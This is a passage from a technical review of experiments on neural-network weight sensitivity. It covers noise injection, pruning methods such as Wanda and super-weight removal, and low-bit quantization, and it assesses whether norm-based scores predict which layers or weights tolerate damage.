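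| Dataset and operation | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, add | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| CIFAR-10, subtract | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| CIFAR-10, multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| CIFAR-10, divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |
| Mini-ImageNet, add | 32.86 | 17.60 | 1.07 | 10.66 |
| Mini-ImageNet, subtract | 15.69 | 5.78 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
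| Mini-ImageNet, multiply | 62.99 | 6.14 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| Mini-ImageNet, divide | 72.36 | 6.38 | 1.99 | 2.52 |

The rows for adding and subtracting are the informative ones because every weight in them moves by the same amount. In both ResNets, changing the largest tenth of the weights did 3 to 9 times as much damage as changing a random tenth. This counts against the idea that a disturbance matters less when the weight is large, at least for single weights.

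Shifting the weights by a constant instead of adding random noise probably exaggerates the effect. Suppose 100 weights each move by δ and all their inputs are 1. If ten neurons have ten of these weights each, every neuron's sum is off by 10δ, and the squared errors total 1,000δ². If all 100 weights belong to one neuron, its sum is off by 100δ, and the squared error is 10,000δ². With independent random noise of size δ, the expected total is 100δ² in both cases. The largest weights of a network probably cluster in certain layers and neurons, while a random tenth of the weights is spread evenly, so shifting the largest weights by a constant produces extra error because they are close together.

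The pattern also fails in the row where Chen and colleagues subtracted a constant from ResNet-18's weights on Mini-ImageNet. Changing any one of three tenths in the lower half of the list did more damage than changing the tenth with the largest weights. All three have the same share, 21.37%, which suggests that the network's performance fell to the same minimum each time. Chen and colleagues give no estimates of variance and treat the effects of small weights as only suggestive.

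Finally, they set one tenth of the weights to zero, froze those weights there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance, after losing the largest tenth, but they recovered from losing any other. (The abstract gives a much smaller loss, of 10–20%.) When they split the largest tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the largest tenth, apparently including the few weights above that band. So even among the largest weights, importance does not simply rise with size. This test measures which weights a network can learn to do without, not how much noise they tolerate.

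### Noise in one layer at a time

*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* comes closer to testing a norm product. Its networks classify molecules represented as graphs of connected atoms. Each network has two graph convolutions, layers that combine an atom's values with those of its neighbors, followed by a linear classifier. The experiment covers 60 trained networks per training method. The noise added to a layer has a Frobenius norm between 0.2% and 5% of the norm of that layer's weights.

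With ordinary weight decay, the average absolute change in loss was 0.00058 for the first convolution, 0.00016 for the second and 0.00030 for the classifier. The layers ranked in the same order at the largest noise size.

The paper also computes a norm product for each layer by multiplying its Frobenius norm by those of all later layers. If both convolutions have norms above 1, as matrices of this size normally do, the product is largest for the first convolution and smallest for the classifier. That order is correct for the first layer but reverses the other two. Kendall's coefficient is then 1/3, which is very weak evidence with only three layers.

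The use of absolute changes affects what the experiment measures. Averaged over the five noise sizes, the changes are 33–35% of those at the largest size. Changes proportional to the noise size would give 35%, and changes proportional to its square would give 24%. The gradient term of the loss therefore dominates, although this is the term that vanishes when increases and decreases can cancel. For a random direction,

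average absolute change in loss ≈ 0.8 × ε × (Frobenius norm of the layer) × (length of the layer's gradient) / √n,

where ε is the relative noise size and n the number of weights. The layer's norm matters here because it sets the size of the noise, but the gradient requires data.

Norm products may work better for comparing whole networks. Two other training methods penalized large weights more heavily in either the early or the late layers. Relative to ordinary weight decay, they lowered the product for the whole network by 8.4 and 11.0 on average, and the first layer's sensitivity fell by 7% and 12%. These results are consistent with a link between the product and sensitivity, but they provide only three data points. The paper measured the product and the noise sensitivity of the same networks but did not correlate them. The rank correlations it reports for the product, 0.60 and 0.65, are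 between changes in the product and changes in accuracy on a different set of molecules.

In other networks, the late layers are more fragile. In *HPD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added noise to one block at a time in a 24-block Mamba model, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Most blocks tolerated the noise about equally well, but perplexity rose sharply when it was added to the final ones. The output projection was by far the most sensitive type of layer.

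Feng and colleagues do not say whether their noise was absolute or relative, so it is unclear how relevant their result is to norm scores. If the noise was absolute, the output projection might be fragile simply because its weights are small, which a norm score could detect. If the noise was relative, small weights cannot explain the fragility.

Aizpurua and colleagues found different patterns in different models. They first replaced the weights of each matrix with a small set of shared values, usually 16 to 64 of them, which barely affected perplexity. They then replaced the shared values in one feed-forward matrix with random draws from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. The table shows the resulting perplexities.

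| Model | Undisturbed | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.08 | 2,260 | 9.76 | 47.30 |
| Compressed Llama 3B | 12.32 | 28,315 | 13.22 | 293.7 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 27.52 | 42.60 | 43.92 | 69.98 |

The most fragile layer was the early one in both Llama models but the late one in SmolLM2, so depth alone doesn't determine which layer is most fragile.

These perturbations are much larger than those in the graph experiment. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 1.42 times as large as the original matrix, yet perplexity rose by only 7%. Sorting the random values before assigning them, so that the largest weights stay the largest, reduced the rise to 1%. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the order of the weights matters more than their exact values. But sorting also shrinks the change to 0.52 times the size of the original matrix, so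 the lower perplexity could be due to the preserved order, the smaller change, or both.

The distance a matrix moves only partly explains the effect on perplexity. In the middle layer of the compressed model, shuffling the shared values among the groups of weights changed the matrix by 1.99 times its size and raised perplexity to 460. The random values changed it more, by 3.10 times its size, but gave a perplexity of only 20.98.

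In another test, they shuffled the weights in SmolLM2's middle layer either within each row, which preserves row norms, or within each column, which preserves column norms. Perplexity rose from 27.52 to 43.83 with the row shuffle and to 36.42 with the column shuffle. Two matrices can therefore have identical row or column norms while one works much better than the other.

In an earlier, cruder test on image classifiers, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*) replaced the trained weights of one layer with either the values the layer had before training or fresh random values from the same distribution. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, fresh values in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, but only the first layer was sensitive to being reset to its starting values.

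Any norm score ranks the parts of a trained network the same way whether their weights are replaced with fresh random values or returned to their starting values, because the trained network is the same, but the two changes differ in size. Fresh random values are unrelated to the trained ones, so if both have the same norm, the change is about 1.41 times that norm. Returning to the starting values only undoes the change made by training, which can be much smaller.

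The distance a layer had moved during training did not reliably predict the damage from resetting it to its initial weights. Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious relation in the fully connected network. In VGG-16, layers that had moved less by L2 distance tolerated resetting better, but the largest change to any single weight in a layer did not follow this pattern. The relation was weak in ResNet-50 and even less clear after training with weight decay and batch normalization.

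ResNets also had many residual blocks that tolerated both kinds of replacement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks, so the branch weights contribute little. The fragile layers were spread through the network, not concentrated at the bottom as in VGG. Small ResNets had more fragile blocks on ImageNet than the same architecture had on CIFAR-10, which is an easier dataset.

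None of these layer-level studies reports a rank correlation between measured noise tolerance and either maximum neuron norms or norm products, so they provide only indirect evidence about those two scores.

### When several layers change together

Zhang and colleagues also reset several layers at once. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, every layer above the first tolerated being reset to its starting values on its own, but resetting all of them together did serious damage. Resetting alternate layers did much less damage, and with a well-chosen grouping, about half the layers could be reset at once. Deep ResNets behaved similarly. Ranking layers by individual tolerance would not show which combinations are safe to reset.

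The interaction is more extreme in the language models. Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the shared values block by block, starting from the last block and always keeping the weights in order. Replacing them in two blocks raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold in all three models. The same kind of replacement in a single late matrix of Llama 3.1 8B had raised perplexity by only 10%. Two blocks contain 14 matrices, and 14 such increases multiplied together would raise perplexity less than fourfold.

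Aizpurua and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to scale drift, in which each altered matrix slightly shifts the size and average of the signal, and these shifts build up. To test this, they adjusted the new values so that every matrix kept its original mean and variance. The perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B then stayed within 1.6 times its original value until they had altered 56% of the network. But SmolLM2's perplexity reached five times its original value when they had altered a third of the network.

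This correction restores the mean and variance of the weights, so it also restores the matrix's Frobenius norm, because the squared norm equals the number of weights times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. The experiment shows that preserving a layer's norm can be important, but not that layers with larger norms tolerate more noise. Scale drift is a smaller concern for ordinary noise, since independent relative noise of 10% increases the Frobenius norm of a large matrix by only about 0.5%.

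### Tolerance depends on the task

The same damage can ruin one ability of a language model and leave another almost intact. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) ranked tasks by how early they fail. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding Gaussian noise scaled to each weight matrix's standard deviation, zeroing random weights, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the rounding method GPTQ. The models answered questions in four formats from 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capitals and answering science questions.

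For each model and type of damage, Wang and Bagci fitted the formula

share of above-chance accuracy kept ≈ exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of the task in a given answer format. At a strength of 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 78% of its above-chance accuracy, and one with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%.

The relative fragility of tasks depended little on the type of damage. After separating out the effect of the answer format, Wang and Bagci found a median correlation of 0.90 between task fragilities under two types of random damage to the same model, and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Under GPTQ, however, the fragility rankings of different models were almost uncorrelated (median 0.095). Longer tasks, such as writing code and multi-step reasoning, did not reliably keep their rank either, so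 the finding applies only to tasks with short answers.

The undamaged model's margin on each task predicted much of the order in which tasks failed. Wang and Bagci measured this margin as the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. In every model, tasks with larger margins tended to fail later, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. The undamaged model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone does not explain the order.

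The size of the effect also fits a simple account. Suppose an answer stays the same as long as its margin is larger than the error caused by the damage, and the damage strength h is proportional to the variance of that error. A task with twice the margin can then tolerate twice the error, and therefore four times the strength, so it should be a quarter as fragile. More generally, fragility should be inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The median fitted power was 1.95, close to the predicted 2.

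The margin worked much less well for single facts within a task, where its correlation with which capitals and science answers survived compression was only 0.09 to 0.13. The correlation was 0.23 to 0.37 for how often the answer appears in a large text collection, and 0.58 to 0.71 for survival under random damage. Fragility also depended on the answer format. Under random damage, writing an answer twice, separated by a comma, was eight times as fragile as choosing it from a list of candidates.

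A unit's norm score is the same for every task, so it cannot determine how much noise is acceptable. To keep 80% of above-chance accuracy, damage strength can be at most 0.45 on the task with a fragility of 0.5, but only 0.11 on the task with a fragility of 2. If strength is proportional to the variance of the noise, the first task tolerates noise with twice the standard deviation that the second does.

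A norm score's ranking of units may still be right. If each unit had a single strength that determined how much damage to it affected every task, damaging the unit with the highest strength would do the most harm on every task, and one ranking would be enough. Wang and Bagci's results are compatible with this assumption but do not test it, because they did not compare damage to different parts of a model. They also cite a study that provides evidence against it, in which damage to particular components of language models impaired particular abilities.

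To predict how much accuracy remains after compression, Wang and Bagci used each task's fragility under random damage, but they also had to measure accuracy on four calibration tasks to estimate the strength of each compression. Their median error for the other twelve tasks was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 when they assumed all tasks decline equally. Fragilities from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own.

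### Training for noise tolerance

Training can change how much noise a network tolerates without changing its architecture. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with random noise on the weights and then tested it with noise of various sizes. They scaled the noise on each filter in proportion to the filter's largest weight, as on an analog chip that maps weights onto a fixed range. (The printed formula scales the variance this way, but the description in the text fits only if the standard deviation is scaled instead.) The table gives test accuracy in percent.

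| Noise in training | No noise in test | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| 0.05 | 78.69 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| 0.08 | 77.05 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

The best results came from training with somewhat more noise than the network would face in the test. Jacobson and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat regions by training against an approximate worst-case weight change at each step. It beat every version of random-noise training when the test noise was small, but did poorly when the noise was large.

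Larger weights alone cannot explain these gains, because the noise would grow with them. Training could, however, increase tolerance by making the weights within a filter more even. A filter with 100 weights of 1 and a filter with one weight of 10 and 99 zeros both have an L2 norm of 10, but the second receives ten times as much noise on every weight. For hardware of this kind, a filter's largest weight divided by its L2 norm would be a more sensible score than the norm, and like the norm, it requires no data.

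## Experiments that remove weights

Removing a weight changes it by its own size, while absolute noise is equally large on small and large weights. A network that stays accurate after losing its small weights may therefore still be sensitive to noise in those weights, or in units with small norms.

For small changes, removing one weight moves the output by about the product of the weight, its input, and the neuron's column of the downstream Jacobian J. Weight size is only one of these three factors, but it can vary widely within a layer. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest half holds about 7% of the layer's squared Frobenius norm, while a random half holds about 50%. This alone gives magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, an advantage over random pruning.

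A fair test of whether particular weights are special has to control for their size. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this for 1,000 targeted weights. It sorts the weights of each matrix into ten bins by size, then removes a random set with the same number of weights in each bin of each matrix as the targeted set. Sizes are matched least closely in the top bin, because it runs from the 90th percentile to the largest weight in the matrix.

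Retraining after pruning is another problem because the result then depends on what the network can relearn. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compares permanent pruning during training with temporary zeroing and temporary Gaussian noise. The restored weights usually started learning again, and removing them at the end of training markedly reduced performance in all but one of the schemes.

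### The assumption that small norms matter least

Researchers have been removing weights from trained networks since the late 1980s. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) credit the standard form of magnitude pruning to Han and colleagues (2015). This method removes every weight whose magnitude is below a threshold, which can apply to each layer separately or to the whole network. Channel pruning removes whole filters, often those with the smallest norms. It is usually used to make networks faster, but defenders also use it against backdoors.

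The main early challenge was *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018). It compares the assumption to the habit, in linear regression, of treating a large coefficient as the sign of an informative variable, which is reasonable only if the variables are on the same scale. If each extra square meter of floor adds 3,000 dollars to the price of a house, the coefficient is 3,000 with the area in square meters and 0.3 with the area in square centimeters, but the predictions are identical. The scale of the weights in a network's inner layers is also partly arbitrary, because with ReLU or batch normalization some ways of rescaling the weights leave the network's output unchanged.

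Ye and colleagues were mostly concerned with training methods that try to drive unimportant weights to zero by penalizing large weights. In their example, a deep linear network has a penalty on every second layer. Training could shrink those layers and enlarge the others by the same factor, making the penalty as small as desired without removing any weights. They add that gradient descent is very slow to find such solutions, so the example shows a gap in the theory more than a common failure.

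Their own method ranks channels by γ, batch normalization's learned multiplier. When γ is zero, the channel outputs a constant, whose effect can be added to the next layer's bias. Removing a channel can therefore mean replacing it with a constant instead of setting it to zero, and even a channel with large weights can be easy to replace. If a channel always outputs between 4.9 and 5.1, setting it to zero changes its output by about 5, but replacing it with a constant 5 changes its output by at most 0.1.

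However, the rescaling problem also applies to γ. Ye and colleagues multiply γ by a constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant to change how training proceeds. (The function stays exactly the same only if the shift β is also multiplied by that constant.) They acknowledge that their method lacks a strong theoretical guarantee.

A small norm can be a good sign that part of a network is dispensable if the training method makes it one. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* trains a network with a penalty on large weights and with noise of a fixed size added to its internal values. A channel with small weights then carries little signal relative to the noise, and large parts of the network can be removed without retraining or loss of accuracy. This works only if the network cannot avoid the penalty when it amplifies a signal before the noise is added.

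### Multiplying each weight by its input

Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, adds the second of the three factors. It scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the L2 norm of its input, taken over all the tokens in a sample of text. For each neuron, Wanda removes a fixed share of the incoming weights, starting with the lowest scores.

Take a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a sample of two tokens.

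| Weight | Inputs for the two tokens | Input norm | Wanda score | Errors in the neuron's sum after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 and 8 | 10 | 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 and 1.6 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.5, and Wanda would remove the weight of 2. Removing the weight of 2 is better here, because Wanda's score for a single weight is exactly the length of the error caused by removing it, which is 5 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Under absolute noise, the smaller weight would be ten times as sensitive as the larger one, because sensitivity would depend only on the inputs.

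Wanda's score is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage, the Hessian-based pruning method. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda applies the same idea to the error in one neuron's output instead of the loss of the whole network. The score doesn't account for the way errors can add up or cancel when several weights are removed at once.

It also leaves out J. This doesn't matter when comparing weights within a single neuron, because all the neuron's incoming weights share the same column of J. Comparing weights across a whole layer is reliable only if the columns are about equally long. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues got better results in language models by comparing weights within each neuron, but it can't be the full explanation, because they did not see the same benefit in image classifiers.

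Half the weights were removed from the linear layers of several Llama models, without retraining. The table gives mean accuracy on seven tasks, in percent.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.59 | 47.61 | 59.33 |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.03 |

Removing a given number of weights from a layer changes its matrix least, by Frobenius norm, when they are the smallest ones. Wanda's changes are therefore at least as large, yet they did much less damage, probably because large language models have a few internal features about 100 times the typical size. A small weight on one of those features can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Where inputs are more even in size, weight size should be a better substitute for Wanda's full score.

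Wanda requires a small amount of data, 128 text sequences in these tests. Path-magnitude, the score from Gonon and colleagues that is unaffected by rescaling, requires no data, but it uses worst-case paths in place of real inputs.

### The most damaging weights

In language models, weight size is a poor guide to which weights are essential, though magnitude pruning only needs it to identify weights that are safe to remove. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single "super weight" in Llama-7B whose removal destroys the model's ability to write text. They compared removing it with removing the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

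| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

This is strong evidence because both removals use the same model, and the harmless one is by far the larger disturbance.

The super weight sits in the down projection of an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an input that is already unusually large. The product dominates one entry of the layer's output, and skip connections carry this huge value through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. The weight, its input and its effect on later layers are therefore all large. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by running one prompt through the model and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down projections. They call this method "data-free", but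 it requires a prompt, so it is not a norm score.

To test the explanation, they removed the super weight and put the huge value back by hand. They calculated that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but the true share may be lower. On two of the seven tasks, the reported accuracy after this repair matches the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. By either figure, most of the damage has some other cause.

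Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Accuracy improved slightly when the weights were enlarged somewhat, so the models are far more sensitive to losing these weights than to moderate increases in their size. A sensitivity score that treats increases and decreases alike would not show this difference.

In a July 2026 re-test, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed the published super weights in five models. In five other models, for which they had no published locations, they zeroed the two largest weights. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for some of the models.

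| Model | Weights zeroed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 |

The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so a large weight can be dispensable. But no model received both treatments, so the second group may have no super weights, or it may have some that the ranking by size failed to find. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the phenomenon is absent from some models. The paper's methods section attributes the coordinates for the two OLMo models to a ranking by size, but its results section attributes them to Yu and colleagues. If the methods section is right, ranking by size did find critical weights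 in two models.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, compare weight size with a score that includes all three factors:

score = −(weight) × (derivative of the loss with respect to the weight).

The derivative reflects both the weight's input and its downstream effect, so multiplying it by the weight gives the first-order effect of a relative change. For a weight of 2 with a derivative of −0.3, the score is 0.6. Increasing the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.006, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. If a rescaling multiplies the weight by λ, it divides the derivative by λ, so the score does not change.

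Datta and colleagues zeroed up to two weights per million in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, then tested the models on coding, mathematics and common sense. Removing the weights with extreme scores made performance collapse rapidly. Llama 3.2 3B scored near zero on most of the tests after losing about 1,500 weights. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by derivative alone, did not consistently cause collapse. As in the Llama-7B experiment, removing the largest weights caused the largest possible disturbance for that number of removals but did not do the most damage.

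The explanation for the collapse is less convincing than the result. A negative score means that removing the weight should lower the loss, but removing the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. The first-order formula evidently fails for changes as large as complete removal. The score identifies critical weights but doesn't reliably predict whether removing them will raise or lower the loss. It also requires labeled examples from the task, and the rankings can differ between tasks.

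Weight size is still informative for the largest weights, as Chen and colleagues' results for the largest tenth showed. A group that large probably includes most of the critical weights, along with many dispensable ones. Weight size is much less reliable for identifying the few critical weights within it.

### How much to remove from each layer

A score that works for individual weights may not work for whole layers. In the models Datta and colleagues tested, most of the weights with extreme scores were in the last layer, but the average size of the scores was highest in early to middle layers. Which layer counts as the most sensitive therefore depends on whether layers are compared by their average scores or their most extreme ones.

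Comparing weights directly across layers can fail badly. In *AlphaPruning*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used Wanda to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 3,134 when they used a single threshold for the whole model, but only to 5.82 when they removed 20% from every layer. A likely reason is that Wanda's score leaves out J, which can differ greatly between layers.

Lu and colleagues gave each transformer block its own share of the pruning, based on a score computed from its weights. They compared the squared Frobenius and spectral norms with scores for the shape of the spectrum. The spectrum is the distribution of the eigenvalues of a matrix multiplied by its transpose, and it has a "heavy tail" when a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. According to the theory behind the method, layers develop heavier tails as they learn, so blocks with heavier tails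 should lose fewer weights.

Their main shape score estimates how quickly the tail falls off:

exponent = 1 + k / (sum of the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues, each divided by a threshold eigenvalue).

With a threshold of 1 and top eigenvalues of 2 and 4, the exponent is 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. With top eigenvalues of 10 and 100, it is 1.29. A lower exponent indicates a heavier tail. Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves the exponent unchanged, because it depends only on ratios. Like a norm, the exponent can be computed without data.

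The table shows perplexity for LLaMA-7B after Wanda removed 70% of its weights, and accuracy for two image classifiers, ViT-L and DeiT-S, after they lost 60%. None of the models was retrained.

| Score that sets each block's share | LLaMA-7B perplexity | ViT-L accuracy | DeiT-S accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 85.77 | 39.45% | 50.49% |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 37.46% | 58.93% |
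| Spectral norm | 246.84 | 32.98% | 53.76% |
| Stable rank | 41.24 | 41.26% | 46.86% |
| Entropy | 41.15 | 49.09% | 58.23% |
| Tail exponent | 23.86 | 55.62% | 60.92% |

The Frobenius norm did better than equal shares on LLaMA-7B and DeiT-S but slightly worse on ViT-L. On DeiT-S, it also beat two shape scores, entropy and stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm), although Lu and colleagues conclude that shape scores consistently beat norms. The tail exponent was the only shape score that beat both norms in every comparison.

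The test also assumes that blocks with larger norms tolerate more pruning, because for every score, the same rule pruned higher-scoring blocks more. A norm that does worse than pruning all blocks equally might do better if blocks with smaller norms were pruned more.

In theory, norms should not be very informative in these experiments. If every block loses the same share of its weights, blocks with larger norms change more, so the relative error is similar across blocks. For normally distributed weights, removing the smallest 70% removes about 22% of the squared norm, whatever the norm is. The linearity theorem implies that the norm is irrelevant when relative errors are equal, but the theorem is a rough guide at best when 70% of the weights are removed.

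*Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses another shape score, the skewness of the absolute values of a layer's weights. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, with differences measured in standard deviations. High skewness means that a few weights are much larger than the rest. For absolute weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the skewness is 1.15, and for 1, 1, 5 and 5 it is zero.

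In LLaMA-7B, layers with higher skewness tended to be more sensitive to pruning. Kang and colleagues pruned one layer by 0% or 50% and all the others by 70%, so they measured sensitivity in an already badly damaged model. Pruning layer 1 at 70% raised perplexity from 45 to 95. They suggest that losing a few large weights causes the harm, but pruning methods mostly keep large weights. The smallest 70% of weights in a skewed layer also tend to hold an unusually small share of the norm, which should make removing them less harmful. Skewness may therefore indicate which layers are sensitive without explaining why.

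Kang and colleagues used skewness to protect such layers when they removed 60% of the weights overall. Perplexity fell in all twelve combinations of model and pruning method. For LLaMA-7B, it went from 10.66 to 9.88 with Wanda and from 10.51 to 8.85 with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights.

These gains are good evidence that layers differ in how much pruning they tolerate, but weaker evidence for any particular score. In LLaMA-7B, the tail exponent is lower in early blocks, so Lu and colleagues prune those blocks less. A rival method based on unusually large activations also prunes the early blocks less. A fixed schedule that prunes later blocks more might capture much of the benefit, but they did not include one among their baselines. How pruning is divided among the blocks matters little when pruning is light. When Wanda removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights, perplexity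 was 7.26 with the same share removed from each block and 7.18 with shares based on the tail exponent.

A layer ranking that works for one kind of removal may need to be reversed for another. Lu and colleagues also compressed LLaMA-7B by low-rank approximation, which discards a matrix's weakest directions instead of individual weights. This time, compressing the heavy-tailed layers more gave better results. In these layers, the strongest directions hold most of each matrix's norm, so discarding the weakest ones changes the matrix relatively little.

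## Experiments that round weights to fewer bits

The size of the rounding error depends on the number of bits, which engineers choose, and on the range of the weights that share a rounding grid. A norm can therefore help predict how much noise rounding adds to a unit. This does not mean that it also predicts how much noise the unit tolerates, and most tests of sensitivity scores measure the added noise and the tolerance together.

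### How the largest weight sets the noise

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, describe schemes that divide the weights into groups, each with its own grid. As with the per-channel grids in *SANAI*, the largest absolute weight sets the step, which at 4 bits is a seventh of that weight. (The formula that Hu and colleagues print gives a fifteenth, which would take a fifth bit for the sign.)

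Rounding a weight to the nearest grid value changes it by at most s/2, where s is the step between grid values. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid values, the rounding error is uniformly distributed from −s/2 to s/2, and its mean square is s²/12.

| Largest weight in the group | Step at 4 bits | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0143 | 0.000017 | 0.0041 |
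| 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 0.041 |

If the second group's maximum is ten times the first's, its rounding error has a hundred times the variance. This ratio measures how much noise rounding adds, not how much the unit tolerates. If the second group is a rescaled copy of the first, and the next layer's weights compensate for the rescaling, rounding either group causes the same error in the output.

The typical size of the other weights matters too. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the largest weight is 0.1, the typical error is 14% of their typical size. If a single weight of 1.0 is added to the group, about 98% of the others lie within half a step of zero and round to zero, which removes them. Their error is then about 0.03, less than the formula's 0.041, because rounding a weight to zero changes it only by its own value.

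So the useful quantity is the largest weight divided by the root mean square weight. *KRONQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to measure a matrix's "incoherence", and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the rounding error. If the whole matrix shares one 4-bit grid, the relative error is about 1/24 of the ratio, by the s²/12 rule. The ratio predicts this relative error, which is t in the linearity theorem, but not the layer's coefficient α.

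Engineers can also lower the ratio. Before rounding a matrix, Lee and colleagues rescale its rows and columns and rotate it at random on both sides. They undo these changes when the model runs. Rotation spreads large weights over many entries but leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, so that norm does not reflect the improvement. With LLaMA-2-7B at 2 bits, perplexity was 8.19 when they treated both sides, 8.46 with only the input side treated and 180.43 with only the output side treated.

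The same ratio suits analog chips whose noise grows with each filter's largest weight. But analog noise is random, whereas rounding a given model produces one fixed error. The gradient term of the loss averages to zero over many random draws of noise, but it can raise or lower the loss of a rounded model.

### Scores that need no data

*Beyond Outliers* (Zhang et al.) compared several scores computed from the weights alone. Each score was used to choose which half of a language model's layers received 4 bits per weight, and the other half received 2. The table shows the resulting perplexity, averaged over two text collections.

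| Score | Layers it treats as most sensitive | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | 7.6 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Rounding error | Largest total squared error | 10.8 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Entropy | Highest entropy of the weights | 9.8 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Z-score | Fewest weights more than one standard deviation above the mean | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
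| Kurtosis | Heaviest tails | 9.2 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Combined | Heavy tails or large, varied singular values | 8.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

The first two scores both roughly measure the norm of the weights, but they rank layers in opposite orders. If layers of the same shape differ mainly in scale, the total squared rounding error grows with the squared Frobenius norm, so the layer with the largest norm counts as the most sensitive. The entropy score uses a softmax to turn the weights of a matrix into probabilities, exponentiating each weight and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For N weights as small as those in language models, the entropy of these probabilities is approximately log N minus half the variance of the weights, so the layer with the smallest weights counts as the most sensitive.

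Neither direction worked reliably. Entropy did better on both Llama models, rounding error did better on the larger Qwen model, and the two differed little on the smaller Qwen model. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant multiplies the rounding error by the same constant, so the relative error stays the same.

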